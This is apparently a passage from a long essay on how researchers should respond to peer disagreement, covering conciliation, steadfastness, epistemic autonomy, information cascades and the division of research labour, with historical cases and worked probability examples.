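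In *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, Everett describes two of his own disagreements. He and his brother compete to estimate square roots in 30 seconds, and each wins about half the time. When their answers differ, he suspends belief until they check. He has also argued about philosophy for decades with a friend who seems to be his equal. In those arguments he keeps his own view, even though he admits his chance of being right is no better than his friend's.

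Everett thinks both responses are rational because they serve different aims. Someone who has to act should believe whatever is most probable on all the evidence, including what peers think. Someone who is trying to understand a problem should judge the arguments themselves and ignore how likely a peer is to be right. Otherwise she will adopt her peers' conclusions without being able to explain them, and the field will have fewer theories to test. But Everett would give his peers' views roughly the same weight as his own if he had to bet his life on a disputed claim. He defends holding an opinion and arguing for it, which is a much weaker position than defending a credence of 0.8 in it.

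Tebben uses self-trust to defend the credence too. He argues that when peers disagree, each has to conclude that one of them has reasoned badly. Missing one curve ball didn't show that the baseball player Derek Jeter couldn't hit them, but missing twenty in a row would have. Similarly, one lapse doesn't show that a researcher's reasoning is unreliable, but if she blames herself for every disagreement, she accumulates evidence that it is, and she has used that same reasoning to reach this conclusion. Tebben concludes that she should usually blame a one-off disagreement on her peer and keep her belief.

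Tebben's conclusion seems hasty. He grants that one admitted mistake hardly makes a person unreliable, and the danger of blaming oneself too often doesn't show that the other person made the mistake this time. Two peers who both followed his advice would each blame the other, and at least one of them would be wrong.

Tebben's argument about repeated disagreement is stronger. Suppose Adam is 80% confident in his own judgement and considers Katie his peer, but they disagree about three claims and he decides each time that she is wrong. He then has to explain why he took her for a peer. If he misjudged her that badly, his judgement is worse than he thought, so he can't keep lowering his opinion of her without also losing confidence in himself. Tebben supposes that Adam's confidence falls by a tenth, to 72%, and then to 64.8% after a fourth disagreement. Tebben stops there, but at the same rate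 it would drop below 50% after the seventh. The numbers are only illustrative.

Disagreement with many independent peers at once also calls for moving, because it is likelier that one person was tired or careless than that everyone else was. (If the others disagree among themselves as well, many of them must be wrong whatever happens, and the case for staying put improves.)

Tebben links this to how scientists spend their time. Alice and most of her colleagues accept a claim that Beth, a leading researcher in the same field, rejects. If Alice had to lose confidence whenever one colleague dissented, Beth could push her towards abandoning a promising line of work. But if nobody ever had to lose confidence, Beth could spend years of public or university funding on a project everyone else considers hopeless. Under Tebben's rule, Alice may carry on and Beth should change course.

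So his rule protects the consensus. In the group of five, the four at 0.8 each face one dissenter and may keep their view, while the dissenter faces four peers and has to move. Tebben leaves room for innovators, but only by denying that they are peers. He says Newton changed physics because he had a better way to think about it. We can see that now, but it would not have helped a colleague decide whether an unproven dissenter was another Newton. The argument also assumes that researchers drop a project once they lose confidence in it, but Alice would still have good reason to continue if she went from 0.8 to 0.7.

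### Yudkowsky against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, objects to settling disagreements by general rules about whom to trust. He criticizes what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people should be wary of relying on their own reasoning over other people's.

He thinks that modesty requires people to throw away evidence. Someone who has studied common errors of reasoning, practised avoiding them and checked the results has evidence about her own reliability. The modest rule, as he reconstructs it, lets her use only the fact that she believes her methods are good, which most cranks also believe about theirs. He then applies the rule to dreams, in which people often think they are awake. If a person may consider only that she thinks she is awake, she should assign a probability of about a third to being asleep. Someone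 who is awake has better evidence than that, even though a dreamer couldn't use it.

Instead of the rule, Yudkowsky recommends spending most of one's time on the question itself and some on estimating how reliable the people involved are, then correcting those estimates as results come in. His example is a dispute with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). He wanted to write a careful script that local groups could follow, and she wanted to improvise a session with volunteers and see what happened. He heard her out, decided he was more likely to be right, and spent about two months on a script that failed. After that, he was much more hesitant to disagree with her once she had understood his reasons.

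The dream argument works against a very crude kind of modesty, but Christensen and Lewis both let people take account of differences in training, evidence or method that a third party could recognise. They rule out only using one's side of the disputed argument to decide who is more reliable. Yudkowsky goes further, which is justified only if qualified people are often wrong in ways that a careful thinker could spot, and if the careful thinker can tell when this is happening. The Salamon story supports learning from outcomes, but it counts against the second condition, because Yudkowsky had weighed her arguments and still backed the wrong person.

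### Who counts as a peer

In *Against Modesty's Bailey*, Mowshowitz discusses a more recent argument about one of Yudkowsky's old disagreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't moving his view towards that of the many smart people who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) much later than he did. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't consider those people his epistemic peers, and Aschenbrenner walked off in apparent contempt.

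When the story circulated online, some readers took the reply as an insult. Yudkowsky answered that "epistemic peer" is a technical term for someone so impressive that one would defer to them without hearing an argument. Mowshowitz objected that this describes a superior. He says that people should split the difference with a peer only until the peer explains their reasoning, and should then judge the reasoning. Conciliators like Christensen disagree, because they think peers still have reason to move toward each other's views after sharing all their reasons.

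Rob Bensinger, another participant, thought that appeals to modesty often confuse social rank with reliability, so doubting a respected person's forecast seems rude. This warning is useful for research groups, where a junior member may defer to a senior one out of politeness and call it rationality. Mowshowitz also points out that a person can know a consensus is too high or too low without being able to produce a better estimate. A dissenter who finds that everyone's instruments read high has a reason to estimate below the group's average, even if she is a worse judge overall.

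Mowshowitz calls it an "obvious mistake" to conclude that someone isn't a peer because they disagree. If a researcher could do that, no peer would ever disagree with her, and steadfastness would become dogmatism. He prefers to judge people by the quality of their arguments and, ideally, by a record of testable predictions. But judging people by their arguments is risky when those arguments are the ones in dispute. Betts argues that cognitive biases can distort people's view of their own abilities without their noticing, so they shouldn't be confident that they have identified their peers correctly. As a check, a researcher can ask whether she would have marked a colleague down for the same flaw if the colleague had agreed with her.

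Outcomes are sometimes hard to interpret. Mowshowitz considers Yudkowsky vindicated because many forecasters, including Aschenbrenner, have since moved their dates much earlier. That is evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, but it concerns only one question, and revised forecasts are weaker evidence than the event itself would be. Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund that bet heavily on his view of AI. Its assets fell from $45 billion to $10 billion after it borrowed too much and had to sell. Mowshowitz blames the borrowing and still thinks Aschenbrenner was right to back his judgement against the market. He may be correct, but someone who thought the judgement was bad could cite the same fall as evidence.

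### The small skeleton from Flores

The philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt looked for the benefits of steadfastness in a dispute about human fossils. In 2003 an Australian and Indonesian team digging in Liang Bua, a cave on the island of Flores, found the partial skeleton of an adult about a metre tall. Her brain was around 400 cubic centimetres, less than a third of the modern average. The team announced a new species, *Homo floresiensis*, and dated her to about 18,000 years ago, when modern humans had long been living in the region. Other researchers thought she was a modern human with a growth disorder.

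The sceptics looked for signs of disease and for similar features in living people. Teuku Jacob and his colleagues argued that her face was lopsided, a possible sign of abnormal development, and that some short people living near the cave also lacked a prominent chin. Robert Martin and others argued that her brain was too small for a dwarfed descendant of *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, because when mammals evolve smaller bodies, their brains usually shrink much less. They suspected microcephaly, a condition in which the brain doesn't grow to its normal size. Other sceptics proposed a hormone disorder or severe iodine deficiency.

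These objections gave the other side specific claims to test. Dean Falk's team compared the inside of the Flores skull with those of nine people with microcephaly and ten without. Two ratios of brain shape separated the groups perfectly, and the Flores skull fell with the unaffected people. Matthew Tocheri and colleagues found that the wrist resembled those of African apes and early human relatives and lacked the specialised features that modern humans and Neanderthals share. Eleanor Weston and Adrian Lister found that extinct dwarf hippos on Madagascar had brains up to 30% smaller than the usual scaling predicts, which weakened Martin's argument.

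Robert Vannucci and colleagues, who remained sceptical, measured Falk's two ratios in a larger sample and found that the skull fell mostly within the range for microcephaly. They said this supported the diagnosis but did not prove it. Falk's clear result had depended partly on her small sample of skulls, and it took researchers who doubted her conclusion to discover this.

De Cruz and De Smedt conclude that disagreement is especially valuable when researchers stay open to a peer's evidence and arguments without immediately adopting the peer's conclusion. Disagreement leads people to collect new evidence and re-examine their assumptions, and it counteracts their tendency to look only for support for what they already think.

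Later discoveries counted against the sceptics' view. In 2016 researchers redated the Liang Bua bones to between 60,000 and 100,000 years ago. That year another team reported a jaw fragment and teeth found at Mata Menge, elsewhere on Flores, from people at least as small. These fossils were about 700,000 years old, far older than any known modern human, so a disease of modern humans can't explain them. Archaeologists had been working at Mata Menge since the 1990s because of its stone tools, so this evidence would probably have been found even without the dispute.

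The case supports holding firm less clearly than it supports arguing. The camps differed in training and in the skulls they used for comparison, so some of them were more like Ruth and Sam, who had seen different things, than Adam and Beatrice, who had shared everything. And a researcher who thought microcephaly had a 40% chance of being right would have had plenty of reason to measure more skulls, though we can't tell from the history whether she would have done it.

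### Dissenters who lost

The scientists whom defenders of steadfastness like to cite, such as Alfred Wegener, are a biased sample. Most geologists rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades before they accepted a version of it, and people remember him because he turned out to be largely right. Suppose that 200 scientists each hold out alone against their field and 10 of them are right. If historians write about eight of those 10 and only two of the other 190, then 80% of the holdouts their readers learn about will have been right, compared with 5% of all holdouts. A researcher deciding whether to hold out needs to know the rate among all holdouts, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

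Joseph Priestley defended the losing theory of phlogiston until he died in 1804. He had isolated oxygen in 1774, but he explained it as air with the phlogiston removed. By the time he died, most chemists had adopted Antoine Lavoisier's theory, in which burning substances combine with oxygen.

Priestley had at least one good objection to Lavoisier's system. When he heated iron oxide with charcoal that he had already baked dry, he got a large amount of inflammable air, which chemists on both sides took to be what is now called hydrogen. In Lavoisier's system, hydrogen had to come from something that contained it, such as water, and the materials were supposed to be dry. Lavoisier's followers suggested that some water had stayed in the charcoal, but Priestley didn't accept this. In 1801 William Cruickshank, replying to Priestley, showed that the gas was a compound of carbon and oxygen, now called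 carbon monoxide, which Lavoisier's theory could easily explain.

Priestley's resistance exposed a mistake in the new chemistry and led someone to correct it, but it didn't make phlogiston more likely to exist. On Kelly's view, he had little excuse for his confidence by 1800, because both the evidence and the opinion of other chemists were against him. Under Tebben's rule, he should have revised his view well before then. He could have pressed the same objection while thinking that Lavoisier was probably right. It is harder to say whether he would have pressed it for so long, and researchers have since used simulations of research communities to study whether groups benefit from this kind of stubbornness.

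## The case for judging independently before deferring

Conciliation and steadfastness are views about how a researcher should respond when her peers disagree, and both leave open how she should form her opinion in the first place. Epistemic autonomy means forming judgements through one's own reasoning and assessment of the evidence. A conciliator can value it too, because a researcher can work out her own answer, share it with her colleagues, and then believe whatever the group's answers jointly support.

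Philosophers give two reasons for judging independently before deferring: independent judgements give a group more information than copied ones, and thinking a question through gives the thinker an understanding she can't get by taking someone's word for it. Coope (2019), in *Free to think?*, traces the second reason to the ancient philosopher Olympiodorus, whereas Cicero valued thinking for oneself because it makes a person free. Either benefit can occur without the other. A researcher's independent guess can help her group even if making it taught her nothing, and she can come to understand a problem that her group solved years ago.

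Autonomous thinkers can still rely on others. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson places the virtue of autonomy between two flawed characters. The Maverick refuses to take anyone's word for anything, so he knows little and nobody catches his mistakes. The Codependent passes nearly every question to someone else, including the question of whom to ask. People with the virtue judge well when to rely on themselves and when to rely on others, and they act on those judgements because they care about the truth. Matheson admits that this account is vague until someone explains what makes such a judgement good. For a group that votes, simple arithmetic can supply part of that explanation.

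### Ash and her better teammate

In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett (2024) imagines a team of five that tackles logic problems with two possible answers. The team scores a point when at least three members vote for the right answer. Ash works through a problem and gets "yes". She then peeks at what Violet, the team's best logician, answered and sees "no". Ash should now think "no" is probably right, but it doesn't follow that she should vote for it.

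Suppose Violet is right 80% of the time, the other four (including Ash) are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. If everyone votes for their own answer, there are two ways for the team to succeed:

- Violet is right, and so are at least two of the other four. The chance that at least two of the four are right is 1 − 0.3⁴ − 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.9163.
- Violet is wrong, and at least three of the other four are right. The chance that at least three are right is 0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.6517.

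The team is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.9163 + 0.2 × 0.6517 = 0.863.

If Ash copies Violet, Violet's answer starts with two votes. When it is right, the team is right if at least one of the other three people agrees, which happens with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. When it is wrong, all three have to outvote it, which happens with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The team is therefore right with probability 0.8 × 0.973 + 0.2 × 0.343 = 0.847. By copying, Ash raises her own accuracy from 70% to 80% but lowers the team's from 86.3% to 84.7%. If all four copy Violet, the team is right only 80% of the time.

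Ash's vote matters only when the other four are tied. If Violet and one teammate vote "no" and two teammates vote "yes", Ash's "yes" decides the vote three to two. Assuming the two answers were equally likely before anyone started work, Ash should put the probability of "yes" at 37% given only her own answer and Violet's. But if she also supposes that the others are tied, the odds of "yes" become (7/3)³ to 4 × 7/3, a probability of 58%. So she can reasonably believe "no" and vote "yes".

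Barnett's figures are 90% accuracy for Violet and 75% for each of her teammates. The team is right 92.8% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, and 90% if everyone copies Violet. But this doesn't give Ash a reason to avoid copying on her own. If only she copies, the team's accuracy stays exactly the same, because when the other votes are tied, Violet's answer is as likely to be right as Ash's. With teammates at 75%, Ash's copying would do harm only if Violet were less than 90% reliable.

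Suppose, as before, that Violet's teammates are right 70% of the time, and let *v* be the probability that Violet is right. An equal vote beats following Violet when 0.9163*v* + 0.6517(1 − *v*) is greater than *v*, which is true until *v* reaches about 88.6%. Above that, a team limited to these two options should follow Violet.

The group can sometimes do better than either by weighting the votes. When errors are independent, a vote from someone who is right with probability *p* multiplies the odds on their answer by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 4 for Violet at 80% and 7/3 for each of the others at 70%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule gives each person a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or 1.39 for Violet and 0.85 for everyone else. Violet and one ally then have a total weight of 2.23 and still lose to the other three, who have 2.54, so at these reliabilities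 the best weighted vote always agrees with a plain majority. Violet and one ally should win once her odds exceed (7/3)², which requires her to be right more than 84.5% of the time. She should win alone against all four only once her odds exceed (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6, which requires her to be right more than 96.7% of the time.

| Violet's reliability | Violet alone | Equal vote | Best weighted vote |
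|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 85% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 90.8% | 97.0% |

All of this depends on people's errors being independent. Barnett points out that if Violet makes mistakes only on advanced problems that Ash can't solve either, Ash's vote never corrects her, so Ash may as well copy her answers.

Ash's own answer is also useful to people who want to pool opinions later. In another of Barnett's examples, Ash and Violet are equally good doctors who reach opposite diagnoses. After a disagreement, Ash always suspends judgement and Violet never changes her mind. A patient who asks them afterwards will probably side with Violet, because she is sure and Ash is undecided. But the two original diagnoses cancel out, and the patient has counted Violet's judgement twice. Barnett would have the patient ask each doctor for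 her "inclination", which is her judgement of the case with other people's opinions set aside. Lewis wanted something similar when he told Adam to go on reporting 0.8. This works best if people make clear whether the number they give is their inclination or their view after considering other people's opinions.

### Agreement among independent experts

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, applies this reasoning to scientific consensus. He calls an expert autonomous about a claim to the extent that other people's opinions of it don't directly influence hers. A colleague who shares new data with her influences her only indirectly, since she still makes up her own mind about what the data show. Autonomy comes in degrees and can vary by subject, so a marine biologist might judge for herself how salmon hatch in Iceland but take a chemist's word about the water.

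The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that autonomous belief is incoherent. If a person trusts her own judgement because she is careful and able, consistency commits her to trusting others who are just as careful and able. Dellsén is willing to grant this about belief, but he thinks the ideal of autonomy applies to what an expert *accepts* (treats as given in some setting) when she speaks as an expert. A doctor who gives a second opinion may privately think that the first doctor is probably right, but the patient has come for a separate assessment of the symptoms and test results.

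He then tries to prove that agreement means more when it comes from more autonomous experts. He measures a group's dependence by taking the probability that all its members accept a hypothesis *H* and dividing it by the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. Independent experts score 1, and experts who copy each other score higher. He compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept *H*, and which are equally likely to agree on *H* if it is true. Bayes's theorem gives, for each group:

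P(*H* | all accept) = P(*H*) × P(all accept | *H*) / P(all accept)

Both terms in the numerator are the same for the two groups, but the more dependent group has a larger denominator, so its agreement is weaker evidence for *H*.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that both groups are equally likely to agree when *H* is true. Dependence makes agreement more common overall. If it doesn't make agreement more common when *H* is true, all the extra agreement must occur when *H* is false. If Dellsén had instead held fixed the chance of agreeing on a false *H*, the dependent group would have come out as more reliable. He also offers a weaker alternative to his assumption, but given the rest of his set-up, it is mathematically equivalent to the conclusion.

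So it matters how the experts came to depend on each other. Suppose *H* starts at 0.5, and each of two experts accepts it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If they judge independently, both accept a true *H* with probability 0.49 and a false one with probability 0.09, so their agreement makes *H* 84% likely. If the second expert instead copies the first in half of all cases, those probabilities rise to 0.595 and 0.195, and agreement makes *H* only 75% likely. But suppose they discuss their reasons, and each clears up a misunderstanding that was keeping the other from accepting true hypotheses. The probability that both accept a true *H* might then rise to 0.6 while the probability for a false one stays at 0.09, and agreement would make *H* 87% likely. Dellsén's measure of dependence can't distinguish copying from argument, although his definition of autonomy does.

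He claims only that autonomy among experts always has some value. He allows that the disadvantage of reaching agreement later, or less often, may outweigh that value, but he doesn't try to say when it would.

### Information cascades

Copying can do much more damage when people announce their views one after another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which each person does best to follow the people before her, whatever her own information suggests.

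Suppose researchers must say, one after another, whether explanation A or B is right. Each has run one private experiment, which points to the right explanation 70% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but don't see the data behind them.

1. The first researcher announces whatever her experiment suggests, say A.
2. The second researcher can tell what the first one found. If his own experiment also suggests A, he says A. If it suggests B, the evidence is evenly balanced. Assume that he then goes with his own result.
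3. If both have said A, the third researcher knows of two results in favour of A. Even if her own experiment suggests B, A is still 70% likely, so she says A.
4. The fourth researcher realises that the third would have said A regardless, so he has learned nothing from her. He is in the position she was in, and he says A too. So does everyone after him.

Nobody in this line has made a mistake, but the experiments from the third researcher on are wasted. The first two results are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they cancel out and the third researcher starts afresh, so the line settles on the wrong explanation with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 15.5%. (If people with balanced evidence toss a coin instead, this rises to about 25%.) A thousand researchers in a row would be right about 84.5% of the time, hardly better than five voting independently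 (83.7%). A hundred and one voting independently would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

A cascade is also fragile. Even if a thousand people agree on A, their agreement rests on two experiments, which make A 84% likely. One public test that is 90% reliable and favours B would lower that to 38%. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour can reverse suddenly.

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the idea in a laboratory. The experimenters picked one of two urns without showing which, and each participant privately saw a draw from it. Participants then took turns guessing the urn in front of the others, and were paid if they guessed correctly. When the early guesses agreed, it was rational for later participants to follow them, whatever they had drawn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible. The experiment shows that people will set aside their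 own evidence when the odds favor following others. It can't show how often this happens in research fields, since scientists usually publish their data as well as their conclusions.

Publishing the data or announcing credences would prevent the cascade in the example. If the first two researchers say A, the third researcher's credence in A is 0.70 if her own result favours B and 0.93 if it favours A. Her verdict is A either way, but anyone who hears her credence can work out what she found. More generally, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), learning from others can pool information efficiently, but it can also block learning completely.

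### Seeing other people's estimates

The results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether social influence makes groups less accurate. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, depending on the condition, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual estimates.

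When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they became more confident, but their collective estimate didn't become noticeably more accurate. The truth also became more likely to lie near the edge of the range of estimates or outside it, so the range would mislead anyone who used it to locate the answer.

The individual students became more accurate, though. If estimates converge and their average is no worse, the typical individual must have got closer to the truth, by the same arithmetic that favoured averaging Adam's and Beatrice's credences. Similarly, when Ash copies Violet, Ash becomes more accurate but her team doesn't benefit.

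Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) reported a more favourable result for social influence in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks, such as judging the number of calories in a pictured meal. Some worked alone, and others were in networks of forty people. The networks were either decentralised, with everyone connected to the same number of others, or centralised, with one person connected to everybody. Each participant gave an estimate and revised it twice. Before each revision, people in the networks saw the average answer of those they were connected to.

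In the decentralised networks, the group's average became more accurate even as people's estimates converged. In the centralised networks, the person in the middle pulled others' estimates towards their own, and the group was more likely to become less accurate.

The decentralised groups improved because people whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less. Suppose the true number is 100, and three people guess 100, 160 and 190, for an average of 150. If each of them moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group's average is still 150. If only the second and third people move, to 152.5 and 160, the average falls to 137.5. This gives some support to steadfastness, but only where the people who hold firm are usually the ones who are right. People may have a fair sense of how well they judge calories, but Priestley's persistence with phlogiston suggests that it is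 harder for them to know how well they judge theories.

The shape of the network can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because the Zurich groups had no central member either. With only twelve groups, Lorenz and his colleagues could also have missed a modest improvement. For a research group, it may matter more that both studies collected an independent answer from everyone before showing them anything, so even the more favourable result comes from people who had first judged for themselves. We can't tell from either study how people would have done if they had seen the others' answers before forming a view, as the later members of a cascade do.

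### What a person gains by working it out

*Why Think for Yourself?* (Matheson, 2022) starts from the fact that, for almost any question, someone else is better placed to find the answer. For example, a sports fan hears on the radio that the hockey player Wayne Gretzky had so many assists that he would still lead in all-time points if he had never scored a goal. The fan could check this by going through the records of every game, but that would take ages and he would probably miscount, so he is better off believing the radio.

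Matheson replies that people can gain understanding as well as true beliefs. For example, Dana, a logic student, believes on her professor's word that De Morgan's laws (rules for rewriting the negation of an "and" or an "or") never lead from truth to falsehood. Her belief is true and well supported, and may even be knowledge, but one night she also comes to understand why it is true. Zagzebski agrees with this part of the case for autonomy, and says that "we can only get understanding on our own."

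Understanding also helps a person deal with new evidence. In Matheson's example, a reliable source tells Bill that butter is healthier than margarine, and Bill believes it. Then he hears that a certain set of studies was seriously flawed. If he doesn't know whether his source relied on those studies, he can't tell whether to change his mind. A researcher who has adopted a colleague's view of a theory has the same problem each time an experiment fails. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 forum post, similarly argues that borrowed opinions can't guide action well because they come without the detail that produced them. Alignment researchers often give this as a reason to develop inside views, meaning models they have worked out themselves.

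Barnett thinks a person can keep this kind of understanding even after deferring. In his example, Ash correctly explains why a species of cicada emerges every 13 years. Its predators emerge every 2, 3 or 4 years, and a brood with a prime-numbered cycle rarely coincides with them. If they started in step, a 12-year brood would meet all three every time it emerged, while a 13-year brood would meet the 4-year predator only once in 52 years. Violet then tells Ash that she has a better explanation but doesn't say what it is, and Ash stops believing her own. Ash could presumably still give her explanation, answer objections to it and point out what is wrong with its rivals.

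People who try to work a problem out for themselves can fail. Another of Matheson's characters, Carl, reads the main books and papers on climate change, gets lost in the statistics, and goes back to trusting the scientists. Matheson argues that Carl has still learned what the debate is about and where his own limits are. That seems true, but the reading may still not have been worth Carl's time, and Matheson accepts that thinking for oneself sometimes does more harm than good.

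This defence also doesn't require anyone to judge *before* deferring. Matheson says his argument counts only against mere deference, which is accepting an answer without also thinking about it. Dana believed her professor first and understood the rule afterwards, and she lost nothing by it. But the group's need for information does make the order important. Barnett notes that Ash could in principle see Violet's answer first and still reach her own conclusion from the problem alone. However, someone who already knows the star's answer may check her work harder when her own answer differs, or stop as soon as it matches, and nobody can easily tell afterwards whether she did.

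### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

Zagzebski's later work goes further than saying that people should trust others as much as themselves. According to *Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy*, she holds that a layperson who learns what an authority believes gains a reason to believe it that replaces the reasons she already had. Philosophers call this the preemption thesis. On this view, a patient who learns her doctor's diagnosis should drop her own hunch about her symptoms rather than weigh it against the diagnosis.

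Someone who overrules a better judge whenever her own reasons seem strong enough will usually make things worse. If Violet is right 80% of the time and Ash 70%, Violet is right and Ash wrong on 24% of problems, while Ash is right and Violet wrong on 14%. So when they disagree, Violet is right 63% of the time. If Ash has only their two answers to go on, and no special reason to distrust Violet on the problem at hand, she should choose Violet's answer every time.

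But Ash can still use her own answer to decide how confident to be in Violet's. If she discards it, she has to give Violet's answer a credence of 80% whether or not they agree. If she keeps it, she should give Violet's answer 90% when they agree and 63% when they don't. Both policies are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the lower Brier score, at 0.143 against 0.160. Keeping her answer can also change what she does. The risky treatment considered earlier was worth starting only at a credence above 83%. She would never reach that if she discarded her own answer, but if she kept it, she would start the treatment when she and Violet agreed.

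The difference shrinks as the gap in ability between the two people grows. If Ash did no better than chance, her answer would carry no information, and 80% would be right in every case. Preemption is therefore a reasonable rule for a layperson deferring to a specialist. It suits a research group less well, because its members are usually close enough in ability that each knows something relevant to the others' mistakes. Even a layperson needs to keep some of her own reasons, or she would have to believe Elga's forecaster about the eggplants.

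Zagzebski accepts a form of autonomy, which she describes as a person's self-direction in forming beliefs. She thinks a conscientious person will often direct herself to defer. Matheson agrees that autonomy can include deferring, but objects that she treats doing one's best as enough, when a person can try hard to choose whom to trust and still choose badly.

The remaining objection is that nobody has time to judge everything for herself, and a person who insists on trying insults the people around her. If Matheson's partner tells him the dogs have been fed, he should not need to inspect the evidence before believing it. Matheson answers that people have the strongest reason to think for themselves where they are experts, because others will rely on their judgment there.

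Voting in a group of experts gives some idea of how much time independent judgment takes. Suppose each member needs an hour to work through a problem. Violet alone takes one hour and is right 80% of the time. A vote among Violet and two others takes three hours in total and is right 82.6% of the time, while a vote among all five takes five hours and is right 86.3% of the time. Gaining 6.3 percentage points isn't worth four extra hours for a minor purchase, but it is well worth the time if the group is about to spend two years on the answer.

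## The case for lowering confidence but keeping the conjecture

Several philosophers think that a researcher whose peers disagree with her can become less confident in a theory and still keep developing it, as Priestley could have done with phlogiston. They think the disagreement affects what she should believe but doesn't determine what she should work on, argue for or publish.

In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher gives the example of Ellie, an entomologist who studies the Madagascan sunset moth. Most entomologists, including Ellie, think the moth's bright colours warn predators that it is toxic. She takes up a newer theory, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, because hardly anyone is working on it. She gathers evidence for it, defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

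Ellie agrees with her colleagues about which theory is more likely and dissents only by working on the other one. If her behaviour is reasonable, a group can keep pursuing a minority theory even after all its members have come to hold the same credence in it.

### Ten researchers who agree

Suppose ten researchers have shared their evidence and opinions, and all now give theory A a credence of 0.7 and theory B 0.3. Exactly one theory is true. Each researcher who works on the true theory has an independent 30% chance of proving it, and nobody can prove the false one.

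1. If all ten work on A and A is true, the chance that they all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.0282. (Each person's chance of failing happens to be 0.7 as well.) At least one of them succeeds with probability 0.9718.
2. But A is true with probability only 0.7, so the group's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9718 = 0.680.
3. If six work on A and four on B, the six succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.8824 if A is true, and the four succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.7599 if B is true.
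4. The group's chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.8824 + 0.3 × 0.7599 = 0.846.

The group's chance rises from 68.0% to 84.6%, and no other division does better. The tenth person on A adds less than one percentage point, because the other nine would almost certainly have proved A without her, but she adds nine points if she moves to B.

This depends on having so many people working on A that one more adds little. If the problem were so hard that each person had only a 3% chance of proving the true theory, the group would succeed 18.4% of the time if everyone worked on A and 17.7% if one person worked on B. Small groups with hard problems may therefore do best to concentrate on the likelier theory.

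### Who takes the less likely theory

Each of the ten has a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) of proving the true theory herself if she works on A, and a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) if she works on B. If each chooses the theory that gives her the better chance, nobody works on B. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher drew attention to this kind of conflict between individual and group interests. Fleisher explains that Kitcher, and later Michael Strevens, looked for a solution in the way scientists reward each other. Under what they call the priority rule, all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first, which gives people who want prestige a reason to avoid crowded projects.

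Suppose credit for the proof is worth 100 points, and everyone who proves the true theory is equally likely to have been first. If all ten work on A, each can expect a tenth of 68.0 points, or 6.8. Someone who switched to B could expect 9.0.

| On A | On B | Group's chance of success | Expected credit, each person on A | Expected credit, each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 68.0% | 6.8 | – |
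| 9 | 1 | 76.2% | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 81.3% | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 83.9% | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 84.6% | 10.3 | 5.7 |

Once two people are on B, nobody can expect to gain credit by switching. Ten people who cared only about credit would therefore achieve about four-fifths of the possible gain, even though they all agree about the evidence.

Strevens also describes a scheme that rewards each researcher for how much she adds to her project's chance of success. In this example, it would produce the best division, with six people on A and four on B. The fourth person on B adds 3.1 percentage points to the group's chance of success, but would add only 2.5 as the seventh person on A. A fifth person on B would add 2.2, compared with 3.5 as the sixth person on A.

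Fleisher doesn't want good science to depend on ambition, partly because people who want prestige can also get it by fraud. He proposes that researchers should care directly about how much they contribute to the group. Kitcher had briefly considered a similar idea and dismissed it as "redefinition", because it removes the conflict between individual and group by counting the group's good as part of what is rational for the individual. Fleisher's proposal does seem to fit Ellie, though, who took up the signalling theory because so few people were working on it.

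People who care about the group's success also need to see what the others are doing. If all ten noticed at once that nobody was working on B and switched to it, the group's chance of success would fall to 29.2%. They would need to take turns choosing, or have someone keep a list of who is working on what.

### Accepting and endorsing a theory

Fleisher uses an old example to explain why it would be a mistake to ask four of the ten to believe B. In it, an atheist scientist can get a grant only if he sincerely believes in God, and the grant would let him discover many truths. Believing in God to get the grant would still be irrational, because the grant has no bearing on whether God exists. If this is right, a researcher who takes up B for the group's sake needs some attitude toward it other than belief.

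In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin argues that people can't choose their beliefs. Her example is two palaeontologists, Jack and Jill, who disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out or have living descendants. Philosophers tell them to hold firm or to suspend belief, but Elgin says that neither can do so at will. She compares debating what they should believe to debating whether she should be less than six feet tall. People can at most train themselves to respond well to evidence and argument.

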